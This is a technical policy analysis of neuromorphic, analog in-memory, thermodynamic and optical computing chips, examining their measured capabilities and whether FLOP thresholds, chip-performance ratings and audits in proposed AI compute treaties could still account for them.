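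The neuron counts are also nominal. Twelve Loihi 2 chips have a nominal capacity of about 12 million neurons, but researchers needed all twelve to hold the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. That is little more than 1% of the nominal neuron count. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) notes that a processing element in SpiNNaker2 can simulate 250 to 1,000 neurons, depending on how densely they connect. Darwin Monkey has about 50 synapses per neuron, while a neuron in the human brain has thousands.

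Craig Vineyard, a researcher at Sandia, told Hogan that his group was still asking how to take advantage of a system as large as Hala Point. Possible uses included random walks, a technique for calculating how heat or gases spread. Such calculations are useful to science but fall far short of automating AI research.

### Why spiking networks are hard to train

Developers train ordinary networks by backpropagation. The computer works backwards from the error in the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would have reduced it. This requires multiplying derivatives layer by layer, but a spike has no usable derivative. If a unit's charge is 0.80 and its threshold is 1, raising the charge to 0.81 does not change the output, so the derivative is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and the derivative does not exist. Multiplying by zero makes the error signal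 zero, so the computer cannot tell which way to adjust the weights.

The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network still sends spikes forward, but in the backward calculation the programmer replaces the spike's slope with the slope of a smooth curve. One simple choice for that slope is max(0, 1 − |v − V|), which gives 0.8 for the unit above. Units close to firing then receive large corrections, and units far from it receive none. The method has made spiking networks trainable, but the corrections are approximate, and their errors can build up over many layers and time steps. The computer must also store every unit's state at every step.

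Many neuromorphic chips can instead learn by local rules, which change a connection according to the activity at its two ends. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection strengthens if the sending unit fires just before the receiving unit and weakens if it fires just after. This suits the hardware because no error signal has to travel back through the chip. The drawback is that a connection deep inside the network receives no information about whether it helped with the task. Local rules have worked on small problems, but the developers of the largest spiking language models did not rely on them. Abreu and Pedersen (2024) observe in *Neuromorphic Programming* that the hardware often depends on methods adapted from deep learning, though they think it has potential far beyond that.

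Pan and colleagues list further problems with the standard spiking neuron in large models. The leak and the reset make training slower and less stable. A fixed threshold leaves many units permanently silent and others firing too much. The neuron also has to process its time steps in order, whereas a GPU is fast because it does many calculations at once.

### Spiking language models

The SpikingBrain team, based mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, avoided much of this difficulty by converting Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. They replaced its attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to earlier ones, with variants that need less computation. They also removed the leak from the neurons and let the threshold adapt to the signal. During training, the network passes on whole-number spike counts, which a GPU can process like any other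 numbers. The counts become actual spikes only when the finished model runs on suitable hardware.

The team produced models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters in this way, using about 150 billion tokens of further training. They estimate that this took less than 2% of the resources needed to train from scratch. At six operations per parameter per token, the smaller model's further training used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. All of this ran on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. That may encourage countries under export controls, but any gain in their chip supply comes from MetaX's conventional chips, not from the models' use of spikes.

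SpikingBrain2.0, from April 2026, is a language model with 5 billion parameters, converted from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The conversion took 4,656 hours of GPU time on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. The model scored 69.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 81.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 73.1% and 85.2% for Qwen3-4B. On harder problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its best version solved 43% after extra training in reasoning, compared with 73% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Expressing its signals as spikes lowered accuracy by only another 0.69%.

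These results show that a spiking model can keep most of what an ordinary model has learned. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could train a model this capable on neuromorphic hardware, because Alibaba had already done nearly all the training on conventional chips. The power savings also come from simulation.

Other spiking models are smaller and less capable. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that learned by imitating an ordinary "teacher" model on up to 25 billion tokens. A version trained on 10 billion tokens could hold a simple conversation. Not counting the teacher, the full run took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters averaged 31.9% on question-answering tasks and 44.1%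 on common-sense reasoning. Performance rose with size, but going from 0.4 to 1 billion parameters added only 0.6 percentage points on question answering. Such small runs cannot show whether spiking networks would scale as ordinary ones have.

### NorthPole's language-model tests

IBM has the most impressive results with language models on brain-inspired hardware. In one test, it ran a 3-billion-parameter model derived from its Granite code model on sixteen cards. The system served 28 users at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token response, with just under a millisecond between tokens for each user. The cards drew 672 watts in total.

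NorthPole keeps all the weights in on-chip memory so that it does not have to read them repeatedly from separate memory, as a GPU does. The system needs sixteen cards because each chip has only 192 megabytes for weights and intermediate results. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights alone take up 1.5 gigabytes, and the system must also store data about the users' conversations.

The 73-fold energy advantage that Kashif and colleagues cite comes from an uneven comparison. The H100 was serving one user, at 406 tokens per second and 700 watts, while the NorthPole cards were serving 28. A GPU can serve many users each time it reads the model's weights. If the H100 had served 28 users, each at the same speed, it would have produced about 11,400 tokens per second, and NorthPole's energy advantage would have been only about 2.6-fold. The H100 would not quite manage that, so the fair figure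 is between 2.6 and 73. NorthPole's speed per user, about 2.5 times the H100's, is the more reliable result.

DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, extended the design to a full rack of 288 cards that draws about 30 kilowatts. The rack runs three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, each on 84 cards, and together they generate up to 30,000 tokens per second. The compressed model matched the original's accuracy, averaging 56.8 over 19 tests compared with the original's 56.4. IBM calculates that a 120-billion-parameter model would need 440 cards in two racks.

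All these tests measure inference. IBM trained the 8-billion-parameter model further on eight H100 GPUs for up to two weeks to recover the accuracy lost in compression, and only then loaded it onto the NorthPole cards. The tests are therefore relevant to the risk that someone runs a copied model, but much less relevant to the risk that someone trains a new one without GPUs.

### The case against counting operations

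Kashif and colleagues call FLOP thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware because a powerful system might register very few operations. They also argue that learning on the chip defeats audits. An auditor would have no fixed weights to examine and could not reliably repeat a test, since tiny differences between two copies can lead to different behaviour.

The word "inapplicable" is too strong for digital chips, because their makers already publish peak speeds. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) compares them by synaptic operations per second, of which the original Loihi performs 37.5 billion. NorthPole is even easier to measure. Its rack performs 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total processing performance of 480,000. That is about 30 H100-equivalents, and MIRI's draft would allow only 16 outside monitored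 facilities. Thirty H100s with their servers would draw about 39 kilowatts, not much more than the rack does, so NorthPole's advantage comes mostly from avoiding memory traffic and only slightly from more efficient arithmetic.

Estimates of a spiking chip's computing power depend on how its operations are converted to GPU operations. Intel rates Hala Point at 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations per second. If each counts as one multiply-accumulate, the whole machine is equivalent to 0.4 H100s. But a chip that skips silent units may accomplish as much with one operation as a GPU does with many. On that basis, Hala Point would be equivalent to about four H100s if one unit in ten is active, and nineteen if one in fifty is. It would take about 42 years to reach MIRI's 10^24 limit on training at 0.4 H100-equivalents, and about ten months at nineteen.

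The measurement gap is therefore limited. Kashif and colleagues estimate that event-driven chips need about a hundredth as many operations as an H100 for similar accuracy, though they derive this from NorthPole, which is not event-driven. Even a factor of 100 amounts to less than three years of algorithmic progress at the sixfold annual rate mentioned earlier. Regulators could allow for the gap by setting a lower limit for spiking chips. Lowering the limit by a fixed factor would fail if someone found a way of learning with spikes that needed a millionth of the operations, but nothing trained so far suggests that one exists.

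The claim about audits is more persuasive, although NorthPole does not support it either, because its weights stayed fixed throughout IBM's tests. On a digital chip that does learn, the weights are still numbers in memory, and an inspector with enough access could pause the chip and copy them. The inspector could then test that copy, but could not predict from it what the chip would learn later. Mixed-signal chips are harder to inspect. Abreu and Pedersen explain that users can often read out only part of such a chip's internal state, and that chips of the same design differ slightly from one another. An inspector might therefore have no complete model to copy.

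Kashif and colleagues suggest tracking a "weight-change ratio", the number of connections changed in a given period divided by the total. Many chips can send a signal whenever they update a connection, so the ratio would be easy to record. A sudden jump would give an auditor a reason to look again, but it wouldn't show whether the change was dangerous.

They also want manufacturers to publish the energy used per answer on a standard test. This proposal draws on NeuroBench, a set of benchmarks that academic and industrial laboratories proposed in 2023 because each group had been reporting results in its own units. NeuroBench covers the task, the model and the hardware, and records accuracy, delay and energy together. That makes chips easier to compare, but its tasks include recognising digits and hand gestures, and recognising gestures efficiently doesn't make a chip hazardous. Regulators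 could use energy per answer to see that a chip can now run large models using little energy, but they would still need a separate measure of what those models can do.

Commercial interest in neuromorphic hardware is growing. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Sparxity, which sells SpiNNaker2 systems, has installed one with 656,640 processor cores at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre and is expanding into AI inference. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, with the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark. On that schedule, the architecture would arrive between 2036 and 2041, too late to affect a five-year agreement but well within the life of one meant to last for decades.

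## Analog and in-memory computing

IBM's NorthPole saves energy by keeping a model's weights next to the circuits that use them. In analog in-memory computing, the memory devices that store the weights also do the multiplication, using electric currents instead of digits. Developers have reported speeds up to 1,000 times those of digital processors and energy savings of up to 100,000-fold, but these figures often describe a single operation or a chip that hasn't been built.

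### Why moving data costs so much

A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers is at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across. A weight stored in high-bandwidth memory travels about a centimetre to reach it, hundreds of times the circuit's width. In recent chips, fetching data takes more energy than computing with them, as Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) note in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*.

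Running a language model requires fetching a lot of data from memory. A GPU can read the weights once to serve many users, but each conversation also has its own record of earlier tokens, called the key-value cache. For Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the cache for one conversation can take up 8 gigabits, and the GPU has to read all of it for every new token.

### How a crossbar multiplies

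A memory crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. In resistive memory, voltage pulses change the conductance of a thin oxide film. In phase-change memory, heat switches a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a glassy state that conducts poorly.

The inputs are voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage across it. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column wire add up. The current at the bottom of a column is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, with the conductances as weights, which is the operation neural networks use.

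Here is a crossbar with two rows and two columns. Conductances are in microsiemens (μS) and currents in microamperes (μA).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 20 μS, so 4 μA | 10 μS, so 2 μA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 5 μS, so 0.5 μA | 30 μS, so 3 μA |
| Total current | 4.5 μA | 5 μA |

If 10 μS represents a weight of 1 and 0.1 V represents an input of 1, the array has multiplied the inputs 2 and 1 by the weights and produced 4.5 and 5. A digital chip would need four multiplications and two additions for the same result. An array with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once, without moving the weights. To represent negative weights, designers use two devices and subtract one current from the other.

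In-memory computing can also be digital, with ordinary logic circuits in or beside the memory. Such a chip gives the same output for the same input and can run an exact copy of any model that fits, so a regulator can treat it like any other digital accelerator.

An analog chip is not much harder to rate than a digital one, because the size of its arrays and the number of readings per second determine how many multiplications it performs. The start-up EnCharge is aiming for 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts with its EN100 chip, according to Peddie's *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (2026). Total processing performance multiplies that speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations, which is hard to assign because an analog current has no bits. If they count as 8-bit operations, the EN100's total would be 1,600, a tenth of an H100's, for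 about one eighty-fifth of the power.

### What limits an analog array

**Noise and drift.** Devices programmed to the same conductance differ slightly, and their conductances change over time. If the 30 μS device in the example drifts to 27, the second column gives 4.7 instead of 5. Random errors partly cancel in a large array but can build up from one layer to the next. *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* describes the problem as especially severe in generative models that compute their output in many successive steps. The owner may also have to recalibrate or retrain the system periodically, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers who mostly work on such machines.

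Analog devices have limited precision because engineers can reliably set each one to only a few levels. Zuo, Wang and colleagues at Peking University used eight levels, or 3 bits, in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (*Nature Electronics*, 2025). They got higher precision by bit-slicing, which splits a 12-bit number into four 3-bit digits and stores each digit in a different array. Bit-slicing requires more operations, and their chip also accepted inputs only one bit at a time, so multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by three vectors at 12-bit precision took 288 low-precision multiplications.

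Digital circuits have to convert each input into a voltage and each output current back into a number. The sums need more precision than the weights. With 256 rows, 3-bit weights and 1-bit inputs, a column's sum can range from 0 to 1,792, which takes 11 bits to record exactly. With 4-bit inputs, it takes 15 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of levels a converter must distinguish. In a coarse converter, this roughly doubles the energy. In a precise one, thermal noise sets the limit, so halving the gap between levels means halving the noise voltage, which takes a capacitor four times as large and about four times the energy. The table shows both rates of growth, relative to a 4-bit converter.

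| Precision | Levels | Energy if it doubles per bit | Energy if it quadruples per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 bits | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 16 | 256 |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 256 | 65,536 |

Converting between analog and digital signals can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. Engineers call this problem the "ADC wall", after the analog-to-digital converter. In the Peking design, converters take up most of the area. Designers usually limit converters to 4 to 8 bits and accept some rounding error. They could avoid conversion by passing analog signals straight from layer to layer, but noise would accumulate.

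**Wear.** Writing to resistive or phase-change memory physically alters the material, and a device survives only a limited number of writes. This limit matters little for weights that stay fixed, but it rules out these memories for the key-value cache, which changes with every token. Leroux and colleagues designed their cache around gain cells, which store a value as charge on a capacitor. Gain cells tolerate constant rewriting, but they hold their charge for only about 5 milliseconds in ordinary silicon and up to several seconds in newer oxide materials.

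Analog chips still rely mostly on digital circuits to normalise signals, apply activation functions and move results between layers. Moradifirouzabadi, Dodla and Kang (2024) measured the effect on energy efficiency in *An Analog and Digital Hybrid Attention Accelerator for Transformers*. Their analog core finds the three quarters of tokens that matter least to the calculation, and a digital processor then handles the rest precisely. The core reached 14.8 trillion operations per second per watt, but the whole chip reached only 1.65 trillion. An H100 achieves about 1.4 trillion at 16-bit precision. The hybrid chip is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was made on a much older process node, but the results show that an analog core's efficiency is a poor guide to the efficiency of a complete machine.

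### Running language models on noisy hardware

Moving a trained model onto analog hardware without preparation usually makes it too inaccurate to use. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) evaluates language models on phase-change and resistive memory one day after the memory is programmed. In most settings, unmodified models scored close to random guessing on tests of knowledge and common sense.

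The established remedy is hardware-aware training, which IBM researchers have done much to develop. The developer trains or fine-tunes the network on digital hardware while adding random errors like those of the analog chip, so that the network learns weights that still work when they are slightly wrong. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) applies this method to a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. This raised a language model's accuracy on reasoning problems from 38% to 71%, still about 15 percentage points below the digital version.

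The 2026 study got further without any retraining. For image classifiers, its method matched IBM's published hardware-aware results on resistive memory and came close on phase-change memory. For language models, it gained 28 points on average and worked better on larger models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, came within 4 points of their normal accuracy with 6- and 8-bit converters. 4-bit converters lowered accuracy by another 3 points on average.

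Ulmann and colleagues argue that model weights cannot simply be copied from one analog machine to another, because each machine has its own flaws and the model must be trained or fine-tuned on the one that will run it. They call this "mortal computation", because the learned solution is lost when the hardware is. This would help regulators by making stolen models harder to use, but the 2026 results suggest that the obstacle is shrinking, since a loss of 4 points of accuracy would hardly deter a thief.

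Limited capacity is a better safeguard for now. The start-up TetraMem sent the finished design of its MLX300 chip for manufacture in October 2026. The chip can hold 64 million 4-bit parameters, according to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026). Phi-4 would fill about 220 of these chips, and a model with 100 billion parameters about 1,560. TetraMem is aiming at audio, vision and small language models, and it targets 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt. It has also worked with the University of Southern California and SK Hynix on an experimental chip for small devices. That chip showed promising energy efficiency, but the partners did not demonstrate its full potential, according to Shilov's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (2026).

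The largest claimed saving is for a language model's attention mechanism. Leroux and colleagues simulated an analog attention circuit made of 64 × 64 arrays of gain cells, with 4-bit inputs, 3-bit stored values and 5-bit outputs. After they adapted GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model, to the circuit, it performed about as well as the original. They estimated that the circuit would cut delay by a factor of up to 100 and energy use by a factor of up to 100,000 compared with GPUs. Ulmann and colleagues, who include one of the circuit's designers, put the energy reduction at a factor of 10,000.

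Both figures apply only to attention. If attention used a third of a model's energy, cutting that to zero would reduce the model's total energy use by only a third. The rest of the model would still need its weights stored in some other memory. GPT-2 is also far too weak to be dangerous.

### Why training is harder

Companies have good reason to start with inference, which can account for more than 90% of a widely used model's energy use and cost. Training is also much harder on analog hardware because the weights have to change constantly and by tiny amounts.

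A device with 16 levels spread evenly over weights from −1 to 1 can't change a weight by less than about 0.13. If each training step requires a change of 0.0001, rounding would discard more than a thousand steps in a row. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, accumulate small updates and write to the device only when they add up to the gap between two levels. They also keep the original weights fixed and train a much smaller set of added ones. This improved Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under noisy conditions, but the method adjusts models that Meta had already trained on GPUs.

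Writing weights to analog devices is unreliable. A pulse that should raise the conductance by one step may raise it by more or less than that, depending on where the device started, and a pulse in the other direction does not exactly undo it. Writing also takes more energy than reading and wears the device out. In a training run that rewrote every weight at each of a million steps, every device would have to survive a million writes.

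During backpropagation, an analog array can pass errors backwards if voltages are applied to its columns and currents are read from its rows. But mismatched devices distort the errors, so the weight updates go in slightly wrong directions. Computing the derivatives digitally avoids this but requires converters between each layer and the next.

Some researchers want to replace backpropagation with equilibrium propagation. The circuit first settles into a stable state for a given input, then settles again while a weak force nudges its outputs towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the voltages across its device in the two states. No error signal has to travel through the network, and flaws in the devices matter less because both measurements include them. If this worked for large models, it would remove one of the main reasons to train on digital chips,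 but it would not make the devices last longer or store weights more precisely.

### What "1,000 times faster" compares

Zuo and colleagues built a machine for solving matrix equations. In the crossbar example, multiplication gave the currents from known voltages. A solver starts from the currents, 4.5 and 5 μA, and finds the voltages. Amplifiers feed the outputs back into the array until the currents balance, and the circuit settles at 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The machine took about 120 nanoseconds to solve an equation with a 4 × 4 matrix.

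A single analog solution is imprecise, with an average error of 19% in one test. The team therefore used a second chip to multiply the rough answer by the original matrix at high precision, measured how far the result was from the target, and solved again for the correction. Each cycle added about 3 bits of precision. They solved 16 × 16 problems to 24-bit precision in about ten cycles, using 8 × 8 arrays and a one-megabit memory chip, both made on a 40-nanometre process. They also recovered signals in a model of a mobile base station with 128 antennas and eight users. After three cycles, the error rate matched that of a 32-bit digital processor.

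The paper's summary says the approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput of the best digital processors and 100 times their energy efficiency. The throughput comparison is with a single GPU core. An H100 has more than 14,000 cores, so it would be over ten times as fast as the best-case solver if it could keep them all busy. Zuo and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that a core has only a few million transistors. A manufacturer could put many solvers on one chip, but nobody has yet shown that this works at the scale of a GPU.

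The factor of 1,000 is also a projection. The team estimated from measured response times that a design with 32 × 32 arrays would be about ten times as fast as a GPU core on 128 × 128 matrices and three to five times as energy-efficient. The rest of the projected gain depends on much larger arrays and faster amplifiers. The comparison did not include running a language model.

A Chinese start-up, Anatrix, has since put the solver on a single chip, the AX100. According to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026), the chip solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds, and Anatrix says factories can make it with mature processes. Anatrix also tested it on AI training. Some training methods use the curvature of the error to choose better updates, which requires solving a matrix equation. Using the chip reduced the computation needed to update the parameters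 by 92% for one model and 56% for another. The models had only 2.93 and 2.72 million parameters, according to the Chinese trade site RFID世界网's *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026). A model with 100 billion parameters is more than 30,000 times larger.

These solvers create a measurement problem. Zuo and colleagues credited their circuit with the operations a digital processor would have needed, about two million for a 128 × 128 matrix. An inspector who counted the circuit's physical operations would get a much smaller number. The difference would matter little for now, because most of the computation in training a language model is ordinary multiplication.

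### Thermodynamic chips

Thermodynamic chips use circuit noise, which most chip designers try to suppress, to make the random choices that image generators and some other AI models need in large numbers. The basic unit of the chips made by Extropic, an American start-up, is the pbit, a circuit that switches randomly between 0 and 1. The probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s depends on the states of neighbouring pbits and the strength of the connections. The probability is 50% at s = 0 and 88% at s = 2. Training adjusts the connections so that the grid of pbits settles into patterns that resemble the training data.

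Extropic's best-known figure is a 10,000-fold energy saving over GPUs. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) derived it in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* from a very easy task by current standards, generating small black-and-white pictures of clothes. They measured a real random-bit circuit but simulated the rest of the machine on GPUs. They estimated the energy per picture by multiplying eight grids of 70 × 70 pbits by 250 rounds of updates and 2 femtojoules per pbit update, which gives about 20 billionths of a joule. They doubt that such a grid can scale up to complex data by itself and expect to combine it with ordinary neural networks.

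Companies have demonstrated much less in hardware. Extropic (2025) called its first chip, X0, too small to be commercially useful. Normal Computing, a New York start-up, built an eight-cell circuit board that could draw random samples and invert small matrices (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications*, 2023). Its first chip, CN101, produced data in August 2025. The 1,000-fold efficiency gain that the company advertises is a target, and ARIA, its British government funder, says in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that it is unclear how far the approach can scale. Normal Computing plans a chip for video generation by early 2028.

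Researchers in the field are cautious too. In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Normal Computing, describe the efficiency advantage as a hypothesis. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026) presents a rival analog design that generated better images than Extropic's model with similar resources, but it also says such systems are hard to train.

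According to *From One to One Billion* (2026), Extropic has taped out a larger chip, Z1, which has 269,568 pbits and draws under one watt, and promises early access in 2027. Z1 has about 216,000 adjustable connection strengths. Extropic plans a billion-pbit cluster, which would need about 3,700 Z1 chips and have around 800 million connection strengths, fewer than a small language model has parameters.

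Such a machine would be difficult to rate. If every pbit updates 50 million times a second and reads 16 neighbours each time, Z1 handles about 2 × 10^14 weighted connections per second. That is nearly half an H100's rate if each connection counts as a multiply-accumulate operation. But each neighbour's state is a single bit, and with a bit length of 1 the export-control formula would rate the chip at about 3% of an H100, and neither figure shows what Z1 could do for AI.

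## Optical computing

An optical computer does arithmetic with light. Most designs are analog, so they have the same noise and converter overhead as memory crossbars, but a light beam can carry more than a hundred billion values a second and loses little energy on the way. News reports about "optical chips" often describe a faster way of carrying data between ordinary chips rather than computing with light.

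### Optical links

Optical links are already in commercial use. Google has 136-port switches that steer light with mirrors, and the quantum-computing company PsiQuantum has built an 8-port prototype on a chip, according to Downing (2026) in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*. *Building What Comes Next*, by the American start-up Lightmatter, lists four racks of production link hardware that the company showed in 2025. Headlines can make such links sound like optical computing. Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, describes a system from Peking University that uses light to connect standard electronic chips.

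The chips at each end of an optical link still do all the arithmetic, so inspectors can count them as before. But better links make a cluster more useful, because the chips spend less time waiting for data.

### How light multiplies

The review *Photonic matrix multiplication lights up photonic accelerator and beyond* sorts optical computing methods into interferometer meshes, wavelength channels, and systems that shape light as it travels through free space.

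In an interferometer mesh, each number is the height of a light wave, and a negative number is a wave shifted by half a cycle. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer has two parallel channels for light. A coupler mixes the two beams equally, a phase shifter (usually a small heater) delays one of them by an angle θ, and a second coupler mixes them again. Waves that arrive in step add up, and waves that arrive out of step cancel. For inputs a and b, and ignoring a delay common to both outputs, the result is

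output 1 = sin(θ/2)·a + cos(θ/2)·b

output 2 = cos(θ/2)·a − sin(θ/2)·b.

If θ is about 74 degrees, the sine of θ/2 is 0.6 and the cosine is 0.8. Inputs of 1 and 2 then give 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Passing the light through the device has multiplied a vector by a 2 × 2 matrix. But a photodetector measures a wave's power, which is the square of its height, so it would read 4.84 and 0.16. To recover the minus sign, the machine has to compare the output with a reference beam.

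The two output powers add up to 5, the same as the input powers, because the interferometer only redistributes light. It cannot multiply by a matrix that, say, halves one input and leaves the other alone. Engineers can implement any matrix, up to an overall scale, by placing a column of adjustable attenuators between two meshes of interferometers. A 64 × 64 matrix needs 2,016 interferometers in each mesh and 64 attenuators, for a total of 4,096 parts, one for every number in the matrix. Doubling the width of the matrix quadruples the number of parts.

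Light of different wavelengths can share a channel without mixing, which allows a second kind of parallelism. A microring is a tiny loop that responds to one wavelength. Tuning the ring changes how much of that light gets through, which multiplies one input by one weight, and a photodetector that receives all the wavelengths adds up the results. Several wavelengths can also carry separate inputs through the same device. In *Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System*, one ring decoding telecommunications signals performed 32 billion operations per second with one wavelength and 125 billion with five, and the chip drew no more power. Rings are much smaller than interferometers, but their tuning drifts with temperature.

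Free-space systems send light through lenses instead of channels on a chip. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Microsoft built. The brightness of each of its 16 tiny LEDs represents one input. A lens spreads the light from each LED along one row of a liquid-crystal panel, where the pixels dim it according to the weights. Another lens focuses the light from each column onto a photodetector, which adds it up. The system works like the memory crossbar, with brightness in place of voltage and a second panel for negative weights.

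A flat optical chip can be no larger than the area a lithography machine prints at once, and both the optics and the routes between them must fit in that area. A free-space system can use the third dimension, and panels with 4 million pixels are already on sale. LED light also makes assembly easier because the path lengths need to match only to within centimetres, whereas an interferometer needs them to match to within a fraction of a wavelength.

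### What light does badly

Between one matrix multiplication and the next, a neural network applies a nonlinear function, for example by setting negative numbers to zero. Without this step, the layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Light beams normally pass through each other unchanged, so most optical machines use electronics for this step. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a processor that performs this step on the chip, though for a small network.

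**Storage.** Light is hard to store, so the weights have to be kept in electronic memory or in the settings of the optical parts. If heaters maintain those settings, they use power continuously. At the 2.2 milliwatts per half-cycle of delay measured on the microring chip, a 64 × 64 interferometer design with two heaters per interferometer would use about 18 watts just to hold its weights. Phase-change materials hold a weight without power, but they switch slowly and wear out.

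Each core in Lightmatter's optical processor holds 128 × 128 weights. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that a core measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres. Each weight therefore takes up the area of a square about 0.15 millimetres wide, several times the width of a digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers. Holding a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 6 million of these cores.

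**Reprogramming.** A machine that cannot hold the whole model has to load new weights repeatedly. The processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* has nine inputs and three outputs. Its converters can send each input 4 billion new values a second, but replacing all 27 weights takes 62 milliseconds, long enough to send each input about 250 million values. The control electronics cause this delay. Faster modulators exist, but the weights must still be moved from memory, which takes time and energy.

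**Precision at speed.** Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached about 6 bits of precision at 128 billion values a second in *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation*. Earlier optical systems running above 10 billion values a second had reached only 3 to 5 bits. The team measured how their modulators distort fast signals and altered the inputs to compensate. They then tested the system on a digitally trained network of 7,840 weights, which recognised 92% of 102 handwritten digits, compared with 95% for the digital version. The speed is for a single multiplier, and it would take about 3,900 of them, all kept busy, to match the peak of one H100.

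Larger arrays also lose more light. Researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities have set out requirements for practical optical computing, according to 科学网's *光计算落地不再“凭感觉”* (2026). To get beyond 64 × 64 matrices, they want each coupler to lose less than 0.1 decibels, or about 2% of the light. Light crossing one 64-wide interferometer mesh can meet 128 couplers, so even at 0.1 decibels each, only about 5% would come out. Some companies have already built 128 × 128 arrays with other designs, so 64 × 64 is not a hard limit. For large AI models, the researchers think a system must be able to grow to a billion parameters.

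### The optical core and the whole machine

Passing light through a finished mesh uses very little energy, and the most dramatic efficiency claims are based on this step. A working computer also needs power for lasers, modulators, detectors, converters, temperature control and memory. Lightmatter's processor combines a million optical components with 50 billion transistors, according to the company's *A New Kind of Computer*. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion per watt at a similar nominal precision.

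Other measured systems have similar energy efficiency. The programmable mesh in *LightIN*, which multiplies 4 × 4 matrices at a little over 6 bits, uses 1.875 trillionths of a joule per multiply-accumulate, or about 1.1 trillion operations per second per watt. Kalinin and colleagues give a figure of up to 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs at 8-bit precision.

Optical chips could improve a lot, since engineers have spent far less effort on them than on GPUs. But Lightmatter itself points out that memory and data movement use at least as much energy in AI work as computation does, so even an optical core that used no energy would at best halve total energy use.

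### What the main processors have done

The table compares Lightmatter's processor with four others. PACE comes from the Shanghai-based company Lightelligence, LightGen from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities, and the spiking chips from Xidian University.

| Processor | Size of the optical part | Precision | Tasks | Where training took place | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 65,536 weights | 16-bit block format | Recognising images, processing text, playing Atari games | On digital computers | Accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic |
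| PACE | 4,096 weights | 7.6 bits on average | Optimisation puzzles | Not applicable | GPU time on the same puzzle |
| Microsoft | 256 weights | 9 bits | Recognising small images, fitting curves, optimisation | In a digital simulation of the machine | GPU energy efficiency |
| LightGen | Over 2 million "photonic neurons" | Analog | Generating and editing images | With a purpose-built algorithm | "State-of-the-art electronic chips" |
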